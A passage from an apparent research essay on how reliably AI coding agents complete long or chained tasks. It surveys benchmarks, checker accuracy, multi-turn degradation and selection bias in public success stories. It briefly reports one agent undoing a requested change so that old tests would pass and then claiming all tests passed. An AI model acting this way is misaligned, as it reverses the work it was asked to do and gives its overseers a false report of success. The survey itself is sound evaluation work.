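The same check gives a worse match for later agents. The GPT-5 figures are METR's, and the Claude Opus 4.6 figures come from the March 2026 fit in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

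| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life model | any | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | about 70 minutes | 0.10 |

If its few failures on very short tasks are excluded, Opus 4.6's ratio is between 0.20 and 0.25, still well below 0.32. A low ratio means that an agent fails short tasks more often than the half-life model predicts and succeeds at long ones more often. For a half-life of 12 hours, the half-life model predicts that Opus 4.6 will succeed at 94% of 70-minute tasks and 25% of 24-hour tasks, while METR's curve gives about 80% and 40%.

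Hamilton (2026) fitted a curve with one more adjustable number, k, which lets the failure rate change during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Hamilton's k was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and near 0.37 for people. A k of about 0.67 reproduces GPT-5's ratio. Hamilton's analysis led Ord to withdraw the constant half-life in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and conclude that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task.

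### Why a mixture of tasks gives the same curve

That conclusion doesn't follow from the curve alone, because the tasks differ. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within every task, but half of its tasks are easy, with a half-life of 40 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour.

| Length of task | Easy kind | Hard kind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 minutes | 99% | 62% | 80% |
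| 3 hours 56 minutes | 93% | 7% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 87% | 0.4% | 44% |

The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.18, the same as GPT-5's. The average success rate drops quickly at first because the agent soon fails nearly all the hard tasks, then falls slowly because mostly easy tasks remain. The agent's failure rate never changes on either kind of task, but someone who saw only the averages would think it became more dependable as it worked.

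Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves a general version of it: if the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can always produce METR's curve. Tasks of similar length do differ a lot, as GPT-5's results near its 50% horizon showed. Zhao also cites a finding that in 83% of the sets of repeated attempts in METR's data, every attempt had the same outcome. If the attempts had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of the sets.

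Repeated attempts can help distinguish between the two explanations. If the failure rate within a task is constant, succeeding on all four attempts at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a four-hour task of the same kind. Requiring four successes should therefore lower an agent's success rate as much as making the task four times as long. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría, in which requiring four successes lowered success only about as much as making the task 2.3 or 2.4 times as long. So length reduces success more than a constant failure rate predicts, which is the opposite of what Ord's revised view suggests. But the comparison assumes that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones, and they may well be harder.

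Zhao tested that assumption with a task in which every step is equally easy to check. The model starts with a digit, multiplies it by one number from a list, adds another, and repeats. The 24-step version is identical to the first 24 steps of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when the task went on to 48 steps. Zhao found the same effect in three further experiments, with a drop of about 32 percentage points in the only one that used a different model, gpt-oss-20b.

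Much of the drop seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. The experiment tested small models on artificial sums, so we can infer little about coding agents from the size of the effect. But it shows that the same step can be harder in a longer job, which the simple formula rules out.

### Twenty requests in a row

Most of METR's evidence concerns separate tasks that start from clean files. In a chain of requests, each one starts from whatever the agent left behind. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026), both at Amazon, measured how much this hurts performance.

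They searched the histories of 140 open-source Python projects for places where developers had made 20 tested changes in a row. Each change became a request, and each run of 20 became one of 280 chains. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the instructions for each request from the developers' tests, which the agents could not see. A typical request takes about 50 new lines of code across three files.

The agent receives each request in a new conversation, with the project as the agent last left it. It can run the code and write its own tests, but nobody tells it whether its earlier work was right or that the requests form a chain. After every request, the hidden tests check the new feature and everything that should already work. The chain continues whether or not the tests pass. Ten models each attempted all 280 chains eight times.

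The agents completed about 95% of single requests when they started from code that had passed its tests. When they worked through a chain of requests alone, they finished with a project that passed every test in an average of 51% of chains. They did this without failing a request or breaking an earlier feature in only 39% of chains.

The table gives first-attempt results for seven of the ten models. A chain is flawless if nothing went wrong at any point.

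| Model | Requests completed within chains | Chains complete at the end | Flawless chains | Flawless chains predicted by compounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.0% | 66.8% | 55.7% | 56.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.8% | 60.7% | 51.1% | 53.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.2% | 51.1% | 36.1% | 39.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73.2% | 51.8% | 36.4% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.8% | 45.7% | 32.5% | 34.3% |
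| Kimi-K3 | 68.8% | 45.4% | 32.9% | 33.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2% | 38.2% | 27.5% | 28.7% |

The last column is p^n, where p is an agent's chance of getting each request right and n is the number of requests in the chain. Cuadron and Gupta measured how often each agent failed a request after getting every earlier request in the chain right. The rate was between about 3% and 6%. An agent that fails 5% of requests should complete 0.95^20, or 36%, of 20-request chains without a failure. For all ten models, this calculation gave a figure slightly higher than the real one, but within three percentage points of it.

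Compounding works this well because the failure rate hardly falls from the beginning of a chain to the end. Every model failed at least as often in the last five requests as in the first five, and GPT-6 Astra's rate doubled from 3.3% to 6.7%. That is a little surprising, since some chains are much harder than others. On the first attempt, all ten models completed 46 of the chains and none completed another 44. Agents should fail the hard chains early, so the chains still intact after 15 requests should mostly be easy ones. The most likely reason the rate doesn't fall is that individual chains get harder as they go on, perhaps because there are more existing features to break.

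The share of chains complete at the end is higher than it would be if errors only compounded, because agents sometimes fix an earlier mistake later in the chain. These fixes are fairly rare, and only 27% of the tests that failed at some point ever passed again.

### What an unnoticed mistake costs

Cuadron and Gupta then tested whether agents did so much worse in chains because they write code that is hard to build on, even when it is correct. They gave agents the same request on two versions of a project, one written by the developers and one written by the agent, which had retried until its code passed every test. The success rate was on average one point lower on the agent's code, and the difference was under four points for every model.

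This comparison covers only projects in which the agent eventually got its own code to pass, which excludes 40 to 64 of the 140 projects, depending on the model. Agents may leave messier code in the excluded projects.

Uncaught mistakes made a much bigger difference. After one uncaught mistake, the agent's failure rate on the next request was 18 percentage points higher on average across the five models tested, nearly three times the earlier rate. Part of this increase occurs because requests that follow an uncaught mistake tend to be harder. Cuadron and Gupta therefore had three of the models attempt the same requests starting from the developers' correct code.

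| Model | Next request fails, starting from developers' code | Next request fails, starting from code with a silent miss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% |

For Fable 5, the difference is small enough to be chance, but for the other two models it clearly isn't. So unnoticed mistakes count against the final result and also make later requests more likely to fail, an effect the p^n formula leaves out.

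The agents tested their work before 97% of submissions. But submissions that followed a clean test run failed 8.3% of the time, against 8.6% for all submissions, so a clean run was almost no evidence that the work was correct. An agent that misreads a request will tend to write tests based on the same misreading.

The first failure in a chain was most often the agent breaking something that already worked, usually a feature it had built a few requests earlier. In one project, Fable 5 changed the format of some output at request 2, as instructed, but the project's old visible tests still expected the previous format. At request 4, in a new conversation, it saw those tests failing, changed the format back and reported that all the tests passed.

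A human developer would normally have updated the old tests along with the code, but the instructions told the agents not to touch them, so the benchmark is harsher than ordinary practice in this respect. In a separate experiment, Cuadron and Gupta let the agents see the developers' tests for finished requests. Success on the next request rose by four to five percentage points for the two models with comparable runs, though some of the gain came from names and conventions that the tests revealed. Those models had been failing about 6% of such requests, so the gain would cut failures to roughly 2%. If the effect held over whole chains, the share of flawless chains would rise from about 29% to 67%.

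### Can another agent catch the mistakes?

A second agent could review each change before the next request. Cuadron and Gupta gave each of the ten models 2,180 finished changes to judge. Half were silent misses, and the other half were correct changes by the same models for the same requests. The reviewers could write and run tests.

The reviewing models' verdicts were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong changes. The three GPT models were stricter, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct changes. Even the best reviewer, Opus 5.5, accepted the correct version and rejected the wrong one in only 19% of pairs. The GPT models accepted their own mistakes much more often than other models' mistakes.

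The agent that wrote the wrong changes in this test had missed all of them, so they were probably harder to spot than an average mistake. They are also the mistakes a reviewer most needs to catch.

A reliable signal from outside helped more, even when it contained almost no information. In another run, an agent that failed a request was told that verification had failed and got one chance to repair its work before the next request. The average share of chains complete at the end rose from 51% to 59%, but the gain varied a lot between models. GLM-5.3 went from 46% to 69%, Opus 5.5 from 67% to 74%, and GPT-5.6 Sol only from 46% to 47%.

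The repairs also caused a three to nine percentage point rise in the share of chains in which a working feature broke. The agent made each repair in a new conversation, without the history of the work it was fixing.

Opus 5.5 repaired 45% of its misses in one round when it was told which tests had failed, and 17% when it was told only that there was a failure. Repeating the message without the test names up to four times raised the 17% only to 29%. A founder who notices that cancelled bookings don't produce refunds therefore helps the agent much more by saying so than by saying "it's still broken".

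People who check an agent's work sometimes reject correct work. Cuadron and Gupta simulated this with two models that kept one conversation throughout a chain. Wrongly rejecting one in ten correct requests reduced the gain by at most two points, while rejecting half of them eliminated most of it.

BOBA-Bench probably understates absolute success rates, because some of its hidden tests are unfair. Cuadron and Gupta had one model label the causes of all 4,787 failed requests and a second model rerun the doubtful cases. In the final labels, 795 of the failures, about a sixth, were due to tests that were stricter than the instructions or conflicted with them. For an agent that fails 5% of requests, removing a sixth of its failures would raise the predicted share of flawless chains from 36% to about 43%.

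Models wrote and checked all the instructions, and no person has yet reviewed them. Half of the projects were also small, with under about 420 lines of code when their first chain began. Larger projects have more existing features to break, so I expect agents left alone on them to do worse.

### Do other benchmarks find the same thing?

*Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on six popular Python projects, with chains of 3 to 11 changes. Its benchmark, SWE-STEPS, gave agents the same 80 changes either separately, with clean code each time, or one after another on the agent's own code. In both cases the agents saw test results and could try again up to three times, so this was iterated use.

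Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 66% of the changes when it made them separately and 44% when it made them in chains. The average for the five models, all from late 2025, fell from 54% to 40%. The effect varied by project. In chains, Sonnet 4.5 fell from 14 of 20 changes to 4 on a project for translating database queries, but rose from 8 of 10 to 10 of 10 on a build tool. With only 80 changes in total, a few projects can determine the overall result.

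These agents also failed in a way that BOBA-Bench mostly rules out. In SWE-STEPS, one conversation ran through the whole chain. Shastry and colleagues had a model sort Sonnet 4.5's failures by cause, and it attributed 20 of 45 to the agent going back to an earlier request instead of doing the current one. A fresh conversation for each request should prevent most of that confusion, but the agent then has no record of why it built things the way it did. The damage to earlier features in BOBA-Bench suggests that this causes problems too.

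*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 36 programs that agents design from scratch and extend over 3 to 8 stages. No agent got every stage of any program right. GPT-5.5 did best, getting all the new features to work at 28.1% of stages, but new and earlier features all worked at only 14.8%. So in almost half the stages where its new features worked, something older was broken.

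Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the code changed during each run. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy, rose in about 76% of runs. Structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity found in functions that are already complicated, rose in 77%. In one solution for a code-search tool, a function grew to 117 lines as the agent kept adding cases for new kinds of search rule.

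Agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and twice as eroded as that in 473 human-written Python projects, and it got worse faster. Instructions to write cleaner code improved the first version, but the code then deteriorated at the same rate.

It isn't clear how much of the falling success rate this decay explains, because later stages may also be harder and the benchmark can't separate the two effects. In BOBA-Bench, checked agent code was nearly as good to build on as human code, which suggests that quality matters less than correctness, at least over the first 15 or so requests. But those agents were extending projects that people had designed, and the instructions named the functions they had to write. An agent that chooses its own structure can make more bad design choices, so the founder's parking site, which was built from scratch, is probably more like the projects in SlopCodeBench.

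EvoCode-Bench, by Shen and colleagues, also tests agents on successive requests. Cuadron and Gupta report that it compares developers' code with agents' code that has passed all its tests so far, and that it stops a chain at the first failure, as StaminaBench does. Benchmarks that stop at the first failure can't measure how much that mistake harms later requests, where BOBA-Bench found the largest effect, only how long an agent lasts before making it.

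BOBA-Bench, SWE-STEPS and SlopCodeBench found that agents do worse when they build on their own unchecked work, but all three tested only Python. Many other languages, unlike Python, have a separate step that checks the whole program for inconsistencies before it runs. That step would catch some broken connections between parts of the program before the agent submitted anything, so success might fall somewhat less over a chain of tasks in those languages. Slide decks and floor plans have no such automatic check, so a mistake in an early version could easily remain in every later one.

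## What do retries, feedback and human correction add?

When the first parking site is wrong, the founder can ask for another, send back a test result or explain what to change. How much this helps depends mostly on whether someone or something can tell a correct site from a wrong one.

### Retrying with an imperfect checker

Suppose an agent builds the site correctly in 30% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The founder orders up to ten sites and stops at the first one that passes a check. If the check is perfect, the founder gets a correct site with probability 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. The other 3% of the time, no site passes, so the founder knows that none of them is correct.

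Suppose the check passes every correct site but also 20% of the wrong ones. Each attempt then has a 30% chance of producing a correct site that passes and a 14% chance (0.7 × 0.2) of producing a wrong site that passes. The site the founder accepts is correct with probability 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.14), or 68%. If the check passes 80% of wrong sites, the chance of a wrong site passing rises to 56% (0.7 × 0.8), and the accepted site is correct with probability 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.56), or 35%. That is only slightly better than the 30% chance that the first site is correct without any check.

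| Share of wrong sites that pass the check | Founder gets a correct site | Founder gets a wrong site | No site passes in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 0% | 3% |
| 2% | 93% | 4% | 2% |
| 20% | 68% | 32% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 35% | 65% | almost never |

In general, if p is the agent's success rate and f is the share of wrong results that pass the check, an accepted result is correct with probability p / (p + (1 − p)f). This probability doesn't depend on the number of attempts, so retrying makes it more likely that some result passes, but not that an accepted result is correct. For 95% of accepted sites to be correct, an agent that succeeds 30% of the time needs a check that passes only about 2% of wrong sites. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time needs a check that passes no more than about 20% of them.

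Retries can do harm when the agent can't do the job. Agent B, one of the invented agents that average 60%, always succeeds on six kinds of site and never on the other four. With a check that accepts 20% of wrong sites, one attempt leaves the founder with a wrong site 8% of the time. Allowing ten attempts raises that to 36%, because the check will probably accept a wrong site at some point when the job is one of the four impossible kinds. The share of correct sites stays at 60%.

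Some real checkers, including most of the models that reviewed changes in BOBA-Bench, are close to the bottom row of the table. A test purchase is a much stricter check on payments, but it can't reveal that drivers who cancel get no refund.

### What a precise test result adds

A test can also show the agent what to fix. StaminaBench, from June 2026, separates this benefit from the benefit of trying again. It asks agents to make changes to a small server, such as renaming a type of record or adding a rule about when a customer can submit an order. A program generates both the requests and the tests from one description of what the server should do, and the agent has a file with everything it needs to pass, so the tests are close to a perfect checker.

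Without feedback, no agent averaged much more than six turns before its first failure. Sobal and colleagues then gave agents the exact failure messages and two retries per turn. All 26 combinations of model and harness improved. In the OpenCode harness, GLM-5 rose from 4.5 to 57.0 turns out of a possible 101 (the first version and 100 rounds of changes).

When the agent learned only that something had failed, GLM-5 managed 10.7 turns with the same two retries, and Qwen3.5-122B fell from 39.4 turns to 2.8. If GLM-5 fails at a constant rate, its 4.5 turns without retries correspond roughly to failing 18% of turns. Two independent retries would cut that to 0.18^3, or 0.6%, but 10.7 turns correspond to a failure rate of about 8.5%. With exact messages, the rate is roughly 1.2%. So an agent that goes back to its own code without knowing what is wrong often leaves the mistake in place, and treating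 its retries as independent overstates how much they help.

For the stronger models, most of the gain from retries came in the first three to five attempts at a turn, and further attempts added little.

The harness determined how much of the feedback an agent could use. Without feedback, GLM-5 did slightly better in Mini-SWE than in OpenCode, but with feedback it reached only 15.1 turns in Mini-SWE, compared with 57.0 in OpenCode. Some runs ended for reasons unrelated to the code. The OpenHands harness raises an error if an agent sends the same message four times in a row, and every later request then fails. This ended 13 of GLM-5's 20 runs there. Other agents shut down their own harness by using too broad a command to stop their test server, and test feedback can't help an agent recover from that.

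In StaminaBench, agents did worse on long chains when writing in Rust, which has a built-in check of the whole program, than when writing in Python. The drop was statistically significant for four of the seven models. Sobal and colleagues suspect that the models have seen fewer servers written in Rust. If so, the check didn't make up for that, at least for these models.

The benchmark leaves out the strongest closed models because a single configuration with GPT-5.5 would have cost about $22,700. Those models would probably last longer with or without feedback. Sobal and colleagues acknowledge that feedback this detailed is unavailable in most settings.

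### A checker for every step

Mathematics offers the strongest case for iteration, because software can check every step of a proof. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language that accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones. According to Anthropic, the work took 11 days and 13 million lines, and the final proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems.

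The agents followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The new part is the checking, which people do slowly. A large prize offered in 1908 drew 621 wrong proofs in its first year, and somebody had to find the error in each. When Wiles announced a proof in 1993, reviewers took two months to find a serious gap, and repairing it took a year.

A proof of this size is compatible with a low success rate per attempt. An agent that proved each intermediate theorem correctly 99.9% of the time, with nobody checking, would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance (0.999^29,500) of getting all 29,500 right. A much worse agent that succeeded on 30% of its attempts, with Lean rejecting every failure, would need 3.3 attempts per theorem on average, or about 98,000 altogether. If it could try each theorem up to 40 times, it would have about a 98% chance of proving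 all 29,500. Failed attempts use computing time, but they never reach the next step, so errors don't compound as they do in long chains of requests.

Real theorems differ in difficulty, and an agent that keeps failing has to find another route or split the theorem into smaller ones. Still, the amount of text suggests that the agents discarded a lot of work. They generated about six billion tokens (words or fragments of words), or about 460 per line of the finished proof. A line of code usually takes about 10 to 20, so well over nine-tenths of what they wrote must have been reasoning, planning and failed attempts.

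Lean doesn't check whether a theorem states what people think it states, so an agent could prove something easier and give it the famous theorem's name. To guard against this, Anthropic used a program to confirm that the final statement matches the one in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean proofs. This check also covers most intermediate errors, because a wrong definition either fails to help or plays a valid part in proving the correct final statement.

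A checker alone was not enough, however. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively, and they contributed only about 7% of the final proof's substantive lines. The run succeeded after the researchers moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that links each theorem statement to the ones it depends on. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group that helped to build it, says this lets people and agents work on different parts at the same time. Tianyi Peng, who works at Anthropic and leads the Columbia research, also sent occasional instructions about priorities, such as asking the agents to finish one theorem soon. This is light guidance for a job that specialists had expected to take years, but the project was not a single unaided attempt, because a person chose a new method after the old one failed.

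The result is weak evidence about work without such a checker. Claude also had a correct human proof to follow. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same job, thinks the result teaches us nothing about mathematics but a lot about what computer checking can now do. The method seems to work at a smaller scale too. In a separate experiment, agents on three personal Claude subscriptions took three days to write a checked proof of a theorem about sums of three primes.

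### Reviewing one's own work without new information

Most tasks have no equivalent of the Lean proof checker, so the easiest alternative is to ask the agent to check its own work. Running the code gives the agent new information, such as whether it crashes. An agent that only rereads its work sees the same instruction and result as before, and judges them with the same model that made the mistake.

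In 2021, Codex was poor at judging its own work. When it chose among its 100 samples without the tests, it got only about a sixth of the gain from choosing with the tests. Codex was a small early model, but the 2026 models that reviewed changes in BOBA-Bench did barely better than guessing, even though they could run their own tests.

Self-correction is also less likely to raise accuracy as agents improve, because there are more correct results to spoil. Suppose an agent reviews its work and repairs a fifth of its wrong results. If it starts at 30% accuracy, the review raises its accuracy as long as the agent breaks fewer than 47% of its correct results. If it starts at 90%, the limit is 2.2%.

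Models seem to change their answers with little regard to whether the new answer is right. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on medical questions. Models that first declined to choose an answer later adopted correct and incorrect suggestions at nearly the same rate, in some cases about half the time. A founder who asks "are you sure?" may therefore get a new answer that is no likelier to be right. The experiment gave models a new suggestion, so it doesn't directly measure what happens when a model reviews its own work without one.

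A model's earlier answer can also affect its later ones. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in which a user asked for code that groups data by one method and later asked for a different method. When its earlier answer was in the context, the model carried over a setting that belonged to the old method and introduced a bug. It wrote correct code when that answer was removed. This is a reason to review work in a fresh conversation, though the same model will still have most of the same blind spots.

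### When more messages make the result worse

Many people don't write a full specification. They ask for a parking website, look at it, and then mention that drivers need to pay by card. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), models did much worse when they received an instruction in pieces like this than all at once.

Laban and colleagues took 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into fragments. In one instruction, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long it takes to have 60. The split version first asks when Jay will be ready. Later messages add the rate, then the target of 60, then the melting. A model that answers as soon as it has the rate and the target will give three hours. The correct answer is five, because melting cuts the net rate to 12 an hour.

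Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and revealed at most one fragment per message. Fifteen models attempted every instruction ten times in each format, for more than 200,000 conversations in all. As a control, the models also received all the fragments in one message as a list. The results for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models at the time, are typical:

| Task | Original instruction | All fragments in one message | One fragment per message |
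|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Querying a database | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Describing a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, scores fell by 39% on average when the fragments came one at a time. When the same fragments came in a single message, models kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the drop. Models did worse in the conversations even though the scoring amounted to letting them retry with a perfect checker. They could give a new answer after each message, and a conversation counted as a success if any answer was correct.

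Most of the loss was in reliability. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues compared a model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile) with its score in its worse ones (the 10th). In conversations, the better runs scored 16% lower than with the original instruction, and the gap between better and worse runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models could often still do the task, but much less consistently. Setting the temperature to zero made GPT-4o much more consistent on single messages but left a gap of about 30 points in conversations.

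Laban and colleagues attribute the problem to models answering too early. The model fills in missing details with assumptions, commits to a solution, and then builds on it instead of starting again when new facts arrive. Splitting the instruction over two messages was enough to cause the drop. GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 65.3 when each new message repeated everything said so far, and to 76.6 when only a final message did. It averaged 93.0 when given the complete instruction in a single message.

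These findings don't conflict with StaminaBench, where dozens of extra messages helped, because every message there stated a complete request or an exact fault. In Laban's conversations, each message changed the task after the model had begun to answer it.

The main dispute is over why models do worse in multi-turn conversations. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that guessing early is sensible, since developers train models to be helpful and users dislike endless questions. In their view, the simulated user behaves oddly because it never objects to a wrong guess, and the model takes its silence as agreement. They propose having a second model rewrite the conversation as one complete instruction, using notes on how the user has expressed things before, and they report that this recovers much of the lost performance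 in models including GPT-5.2.

The objection that the simulated users are too passive is fair. Many real users would say "no, that's not what I meant", and the 39% drop may be too large for them. Laban and colleagues expect a larger drop with real users, because the simulated users always end up supplying every necessary fact and real users often don't. Both effects probably exist, and simulations can't show which is larger.

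Liu and colleagues go further and argue that larger models or better training alone can't close the gap, because the conversation doesn't contain the user's real intention. That doesn't fit the original experiment, in which the conversation eventually contains all the facts and models do well when they get the same facts in one message. Liu and colleagues also describe the relative loss as a constant of about 60%, but in Laban's results models kept 61% of their score on average, which is a loss of 39%.

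Training does seem to help. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to respond to a fragmented conversation as they would to the complete instruction, using each model's own single-message behaviour as the training target. Afterwards, the models reached between 92% and 100% of their single-message performance in fragmented conversations. They had only 3 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, but the result is strong evidence that a good part of the problem comes from behaviour that developers can change.

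Real conversations are also less fragmented than the simulated ones. Huang and colleagues found that about 36% of the later requests in recorded chats made sense on their own. When they replaced the model's earlier answers with one-sentence summaries, a GPT-5 judge often rated the next answer as good or better. Deleting the whole history made the next answer much worse, so the user's earlier messages matter much more than the model's earlier answers. For the founder, this favours starting a new conversation with every requirement learned so far in one instruction, at least when the first site is not worth keeping.

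The newest model that either Liu or Huang names is GPT-5.2, which is well behind the leading models of December 2026, so the size of the drop in current models may be quite different. Guo and colleagues also found a drop on medical questions. When they offered the possible answers over successive messages instead of together, accuracy and resistance to wrong suggestions fell by up to 30% on average, and by as much as 65% for some models.

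### What people contribute in real use

Experiments with real people are rarer, and they measure what people achieve with a model's help. In a pilot published on 30 November 2026, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, METR randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that gives a language model additional training. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

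The better model therefore saved about three and a half hours of human work. Both results came from a person working with a model, so the comparison doesn't show how much the people added to what either model could do alone. It also covers only one task, which suits iteration because anyone can time the program after each change and see whether it got faster. The result could be quite different for a task without such a quick test, such as writing a business plan.

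Comparing two models avoids a problem that spoiled an earlier METR trial, which asked experienced programmers to do some of their work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more and more programmers refused to take part under that condition. The people who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would understate its benefit. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long any one task took. METR's first trial found that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers about 20% slower, but that figure is too old to describe current agents.

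As agents write code faster, checking it takes up more of the work. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, calls review the next bottleneck. Faster agents don't reduce the number of attempts the founder has to check. If 30% of attempts succeed, the founder has to inspect 3.3 parking sites on average to find a correct one. At 80%, the average falls to 1.25, which saves more than half of the inspections. The founder can also miss errors, and at the 30% success rate, overlooking one wrong site in five means ending up with a correct site only 68% of the time, as the table shows.

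Usage records give some idea of how often people step in. In *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise.

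The remaining two-thirds can't all be counted as successes, because a scientist who sends no further message may have a correct answer, may have given up, or may have repaired the answer by hand in another program. Some of the follow-ups are also questions about an answer that was right. Merged changes in software projects are similarly hard to interpret. Maintainers may have sent an agent's change back several times or rewritten part of it before merging it, so the share of merged changes measures the agent and its reviewers together. Measuring what the agent did unaided would require comparing its first submission with the version that the project finally accepted.

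## How do reports of success come to be unrepresentative?

People mostly learn what agents can do from results that someone chose to share, such as a video, a company announcement or a colleague's story. Even if every one of these results is genuine, together they can mislead, because people don't share most of the failures.

### What posting does to a 20% success rate

Suppose 1,000 people each ask an agent for a parking site, and it succeeds 20% of the time. That gives 200 working sites and 800 failures. If 10% of the people with a working site post about it and 1% of the others do, readers see 20 reports of success and 8 of failure. So 71% of the posts report success, even if all of them are truthful.

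The odds of success among the posts are the true odds multiplied by how many times likelier people are to post a success than a failure. Here the true odds are 1 to 4 and people are ten times likelier to post a success, so the odds among the posts are 10 to 4, or 71%. A reader who knew that ratio could work backwards to the 20%. But the posts would also show 71% if the agent succeeded 71% of the time and people posted successes and failures at the same rate, or if it succeeded 2.4% of the time and people were a hundred times likelier to post a success. Readers almost never know the ratio, so they can infer very little about the agent's success rate from the share of enthusiastic posts.

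Retries make this worse. If each person may try five times, 67% of them (1 − 0.8^5) will see the agent succeed at least once. If they post at the same rates as before and report success when any attempt worked, there will be about 67 reports of success and 3 of failure per 100 people, so 95% of the posts will be positive. This assumes that every attempt has the same 20% chance of success. If the agent instead always succeeds on one person's site in five and never on the others, the share of positive posts stays at 71% however many times people retry.

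The number of people who try a task also affects how many successes are reported. If a million people each try a task that works once in a thousand attempts, about a thousand succeed, and at the same 10% posting rate about a hundred examples appear online. Few readers would conclude from these that the task nearly always fails.

### Showing the best of several attempts

A single person can do the same kind of filtering before posting anything. In February 2019, OpenAI presented GPT-2, an early model that continued any text it was given, with a set of impressive samples. A footnote in *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) says that staff had "hand-chosen" the samples but believed they were not too unrepresentative. According to the post, it took "a few tries to get a good sample". About half the samples were reasonable on subjects that were common in the training data,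 such as Brexit, but the model could do poorly on technical subjects.

If half of the samples on a subject are good, three tries produce at least one good sample 88% of the time. If only one in ten is good, ten tries produce at least one 65% of the time. A reader who sees only the chosen samples can't tell which subject has the higher rate of good samples.

The accompanying paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), prints unselected completions of randomly chosen passages. One continues an article on the history of Muslim Spain. It is fluent, but it has the Moors retreating in the wrong direction, north, and gives two incompatible sets of dates for the same period. In May 2019, OpenAI also released a dataset with about 250,000 samples for each combination of model version and settings, so readers could estimate for themselves how often the model succeeded.

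### Choosing a task that works

Devin, a coding agent from Cognition, became famous in March 2024 through a video of it completing a paid job from the freelance platform Upwork. Cognition also reported at the time that Devin resolved 13.86% of the issues in the coding benchmark SWE-bench, or about one in seven. That was roughly three times the rate of earlier systems, but viewers could not have worked out from the video how often Devin succeeded.

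The chosen example of Devin's work was also weaker than it looked. In April 2024, Carl Brown, a veteran software developer, argued that Devin had not done the job the customer advertised and had spent its time fixing errors in its own code. According to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*, the person who had posted the job then released a video supporting Brown.

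Three developers at the research lab Answer.AI later counted their own results with Devin. Of 20 tasks, 3 succeeded, 14 failed and 3 were inconclusive (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025, *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*). One of the successes was a set of research notes whose code was not fully correct. With only 20 tasks, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 38%.

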